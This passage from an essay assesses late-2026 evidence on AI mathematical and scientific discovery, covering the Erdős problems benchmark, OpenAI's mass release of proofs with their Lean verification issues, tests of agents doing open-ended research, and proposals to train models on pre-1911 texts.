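A dated draft could prove that Mestre had the result first, but determining whether Claude reached it independently would require training records that outsiders can't inspect. If it did, the case is a multiple and supports premise 2, since a research group and an AI system found the same thing in the same data. If not, the agents may have repeated something Mestre had told an earlier model.

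Neither finding is a breakthrough yet. Nobody knows what the enzyme system does, and Anthropic has not published the work in a peer-reviewed journal. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, told Scripps News that the results were very interesting but preliminary and did not demonstrate gene editing.

### Open problems on a fixed budget

The most carefully controlled test uses Erdős's problems. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems on his site still open in August 2026. He picked those he considered most interesting and difficult, and included only conjectures whose solution by a human would merit publication in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

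Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five models one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no internet access but could consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Some of Astra's attempts cost up to about $570, because its prices were not yet public and the software underestimated its costs. Adamczewski and Bloom excluded a third solution because it had cost $405.

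They then ran more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts it solved five problems:

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

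Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all the attempts at over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved.

The repeated solutions are a kind of multiple discovery. They measure how hard each problem was for the model, although the attempts were not independent in the historian's sense because they all came from that model. Problem 74 needed almost no selection among attempts, and problem 548 needed about 1.6 bits. The same solutions were far rarer for the mathematicians who had worked on these problems without success. Astra also found more than one argument for some answers. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that the six solutions of problem 74 contain three different arguments, and that the four solutions of problem 126 also contain three.

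Problem 548 shows how small a missed step can be. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and a tree is a connected graph with no closed loops. Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured in 1962 that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 lines contains every tree with k points, if n is at least k.

Astra's proof considers every possible ordering of the n points and counts how often the first point is joined to a later one. If the graph has m lines, the count is 2m(n − 1)!, because each line has two ends and (n − 1)! orderings begin with any given point. A further argument shows that if some tree with k points is missing, the count is at most (k − 2)n!. Combining the two gives:

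2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, so m ≤ (k − 2)n/2.

A graph with more lines than that must therefore contain the tree. Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof surprisingly short and elegant, but mathematicians had looked for one for more than 60 years, so even this small step was not easy to find.

Adamczewski and Bloom also report 172 failed attempts on 56 of the other problems, between two and five on each. If every attempt had a 2% chance of success, all 172 would fail only about 3% of the time. If the chance were 1%, they would all fail about 18% of the time. A 1% chance corresponds to about 6.6 bits of selection among Astra's attempts, which is what a quantilizer with q = 0.01 supplies, so the failures are consistent with a typical unsolved problem needing that much. It could also need far more. Running 100 attempts on each problem would give a better estimate, at about $30,000 per problem if each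 attempt cost $300.

On Epoch AI's scale, the five solutions look closer to major advances than to breakthroughs. Epoch AI concludes that AI breakthroughs in mathematics are real but still fairly uncommon. Bloom also selected the questions, which is some of the most important work in science. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their test measures the ability to solve problems but not the ability to find them, which is often harder.

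Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### Hundreds of proofs at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so about 9% led to a published result. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the families, which would be about 6% of the 4,000 problems.

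Finding one success among 11 problems takes about 3.4 bits of selection, well within what a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could supply. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure, at an average computing cost equal to about three hours of the company's ChatGPT Pro service. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a line from the prompt instructing the model to solve the problem even if it was "open". These results seem to fit premise 4, which predicts many fairly cheap attempts and a filter that keeps the good ones.

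But International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough. The company has not released the list of problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell whether the 4,000 problems were mostly famous conjectures or included many easier questions. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said people should treat such claims as unverified until others can run the model.

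It is also unclear who chose some of the questions. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspect the model posed some of them itself, because those questions are very specific or go against what experts believed. If so, the model did some of the problem-finding that Bloom did for the Erdős test, which would be evidence against the idea that AI systems can only answer questions people give them. OpenAI did not respond when asked about this.

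Independent checking has found errors but has not overturned the release as a whole. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The withdrawn papers had no Lean proofs. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results have complete Lean proofs, while Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives 127, or 34%. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs without Lean code to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

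Lean can confirm that code proves the statement written in it, but people still have to check that the statement is the one they care about. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a problem with the Lean code for OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Anders Hansen's team at the University of Cambridge found that the code does not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution anyway, and OpenAI says the model may have produced two different proofs.

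The strongest candidate for a breakthrough concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis holds that all its nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a region that narrows with distance from the real axis. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. According to Leech and colleagues, the result has a Lean proof that someone outside OpenAI has replicated, and the Lean statement is only nine lines long, which leaves little room for it to differ from the claimed result.

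The mathematician Frank Calegari called this a strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without the full Riemann hypothesis. Yet the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The result is a breakthrough on Epoch AI's scale, but it seems to have come from recombining known techniques, which fits Basalla's account of technology. It is weaker evidence that selection can be modest and take little computing, because OpenAI did not use its standard procedure to produce it. Leech and colleagues infer from this that the result needed much more than three hours of computing.

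OpenAI's claims about three more problems, announced on 26 October, are still under review. It published its proof about the Kakeya conjecture, a problem in geometry, and its disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how fast algorithms can be. It withheld a 1,147-page proof about the equations of particle physics while five physicists examined it. Experts are also studying the disproof, but SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that they say their participation does not certify it.

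The Navier–Stokes solution also shows how AI can make multiple discoveries less independent. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it turned its model on the most famous open problems only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one of them. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had also been working on Navier–Stokes, accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which it denies. Even if OpenAI used none of their work, hearing that a problem had been solved was useful, because it suggested that the problem was worth millions of dollars of computing. In a comment reproduced by Willison, Tao warned that even a rumour of someone's project can now trigger a massive AI effort to finish it first. Two solutions published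 a few weeks apart may therefore show only that one group heard about the other.

### Research without an automatic check

Proofs suit AI systems because a computer can check them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work that has no such check. They gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing for experiments and full access to the web. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

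The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions. The test covers three attempts on two questions, and nobody picked out the best outputs before review. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, though Kirgis and colleagues consider the papers unambiguously poor.

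The agents failed even though they proposed research directions that closely mirrored those of the original authors. They ruled these directions out after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also asked other AI tools to review their drafts. Across dozens of rounds, these tools never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

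This is a more interesting problem for premise 4 than a lack of originality would be. The base distribution contained promising ideas, and the AI reviewers could recognize a bad paper. The agents still discarded good directions because their experiments tested them poorly, much as a careless check in a ten-step project can lead someone to reject the right step. More attempts would help only if somebody could tell which ones to keep. The result also covers only models from mid-2026, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models and more papers.

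### Models trained on old texts

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on texts from before about 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity. Researchers could run the model thousands of times and count the successes to estimate how rare Einstein's idea was, at least for that model.

The test is difficult to do well, partly because old texts are scarce compared with what a modern model needs. Researchers at the University of Zurich and elsewhere trained Ranke-4B, a set of models for studying the past, on about 80 billion tokens, or pieces of words, with cutoff dates from 1913 onwards. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 200 times as many. A model as small as Ranke-4B can't give a clear result either way. If it failed to find relativity, the cause could be a lack of text or computing power rather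 than the difficulty of the idea. If it succeeded, the cause could be a leak, such as a modern introduction in a scanned edition of an old book.

The wording of the question could also give away part of the answer. Few physicists in 1911 were looking for a new theory of gravity, so a prompt that asks for one supplies some of what made Einstein unusual. A fairer test would give the model a broad range of physics papers and ask which problems are worth working on. The researchers would need a way to score the answers without hindsight. They could use Mercury's unexplained motion, because astronomers had measured it before 1911.

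Open problems avoid the leak because nobody had written down the answers when the models were trained. Epoch AI reports that every model it has evaluated on the 68 Erdős problems has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 or earlier, before any of the problems was solved. Those models are like a model trained on texts up to 1911, but with far more training text. As the solutions enter the training data of later models, Epoch AI can remove the solved problems and compare the models on the rest.
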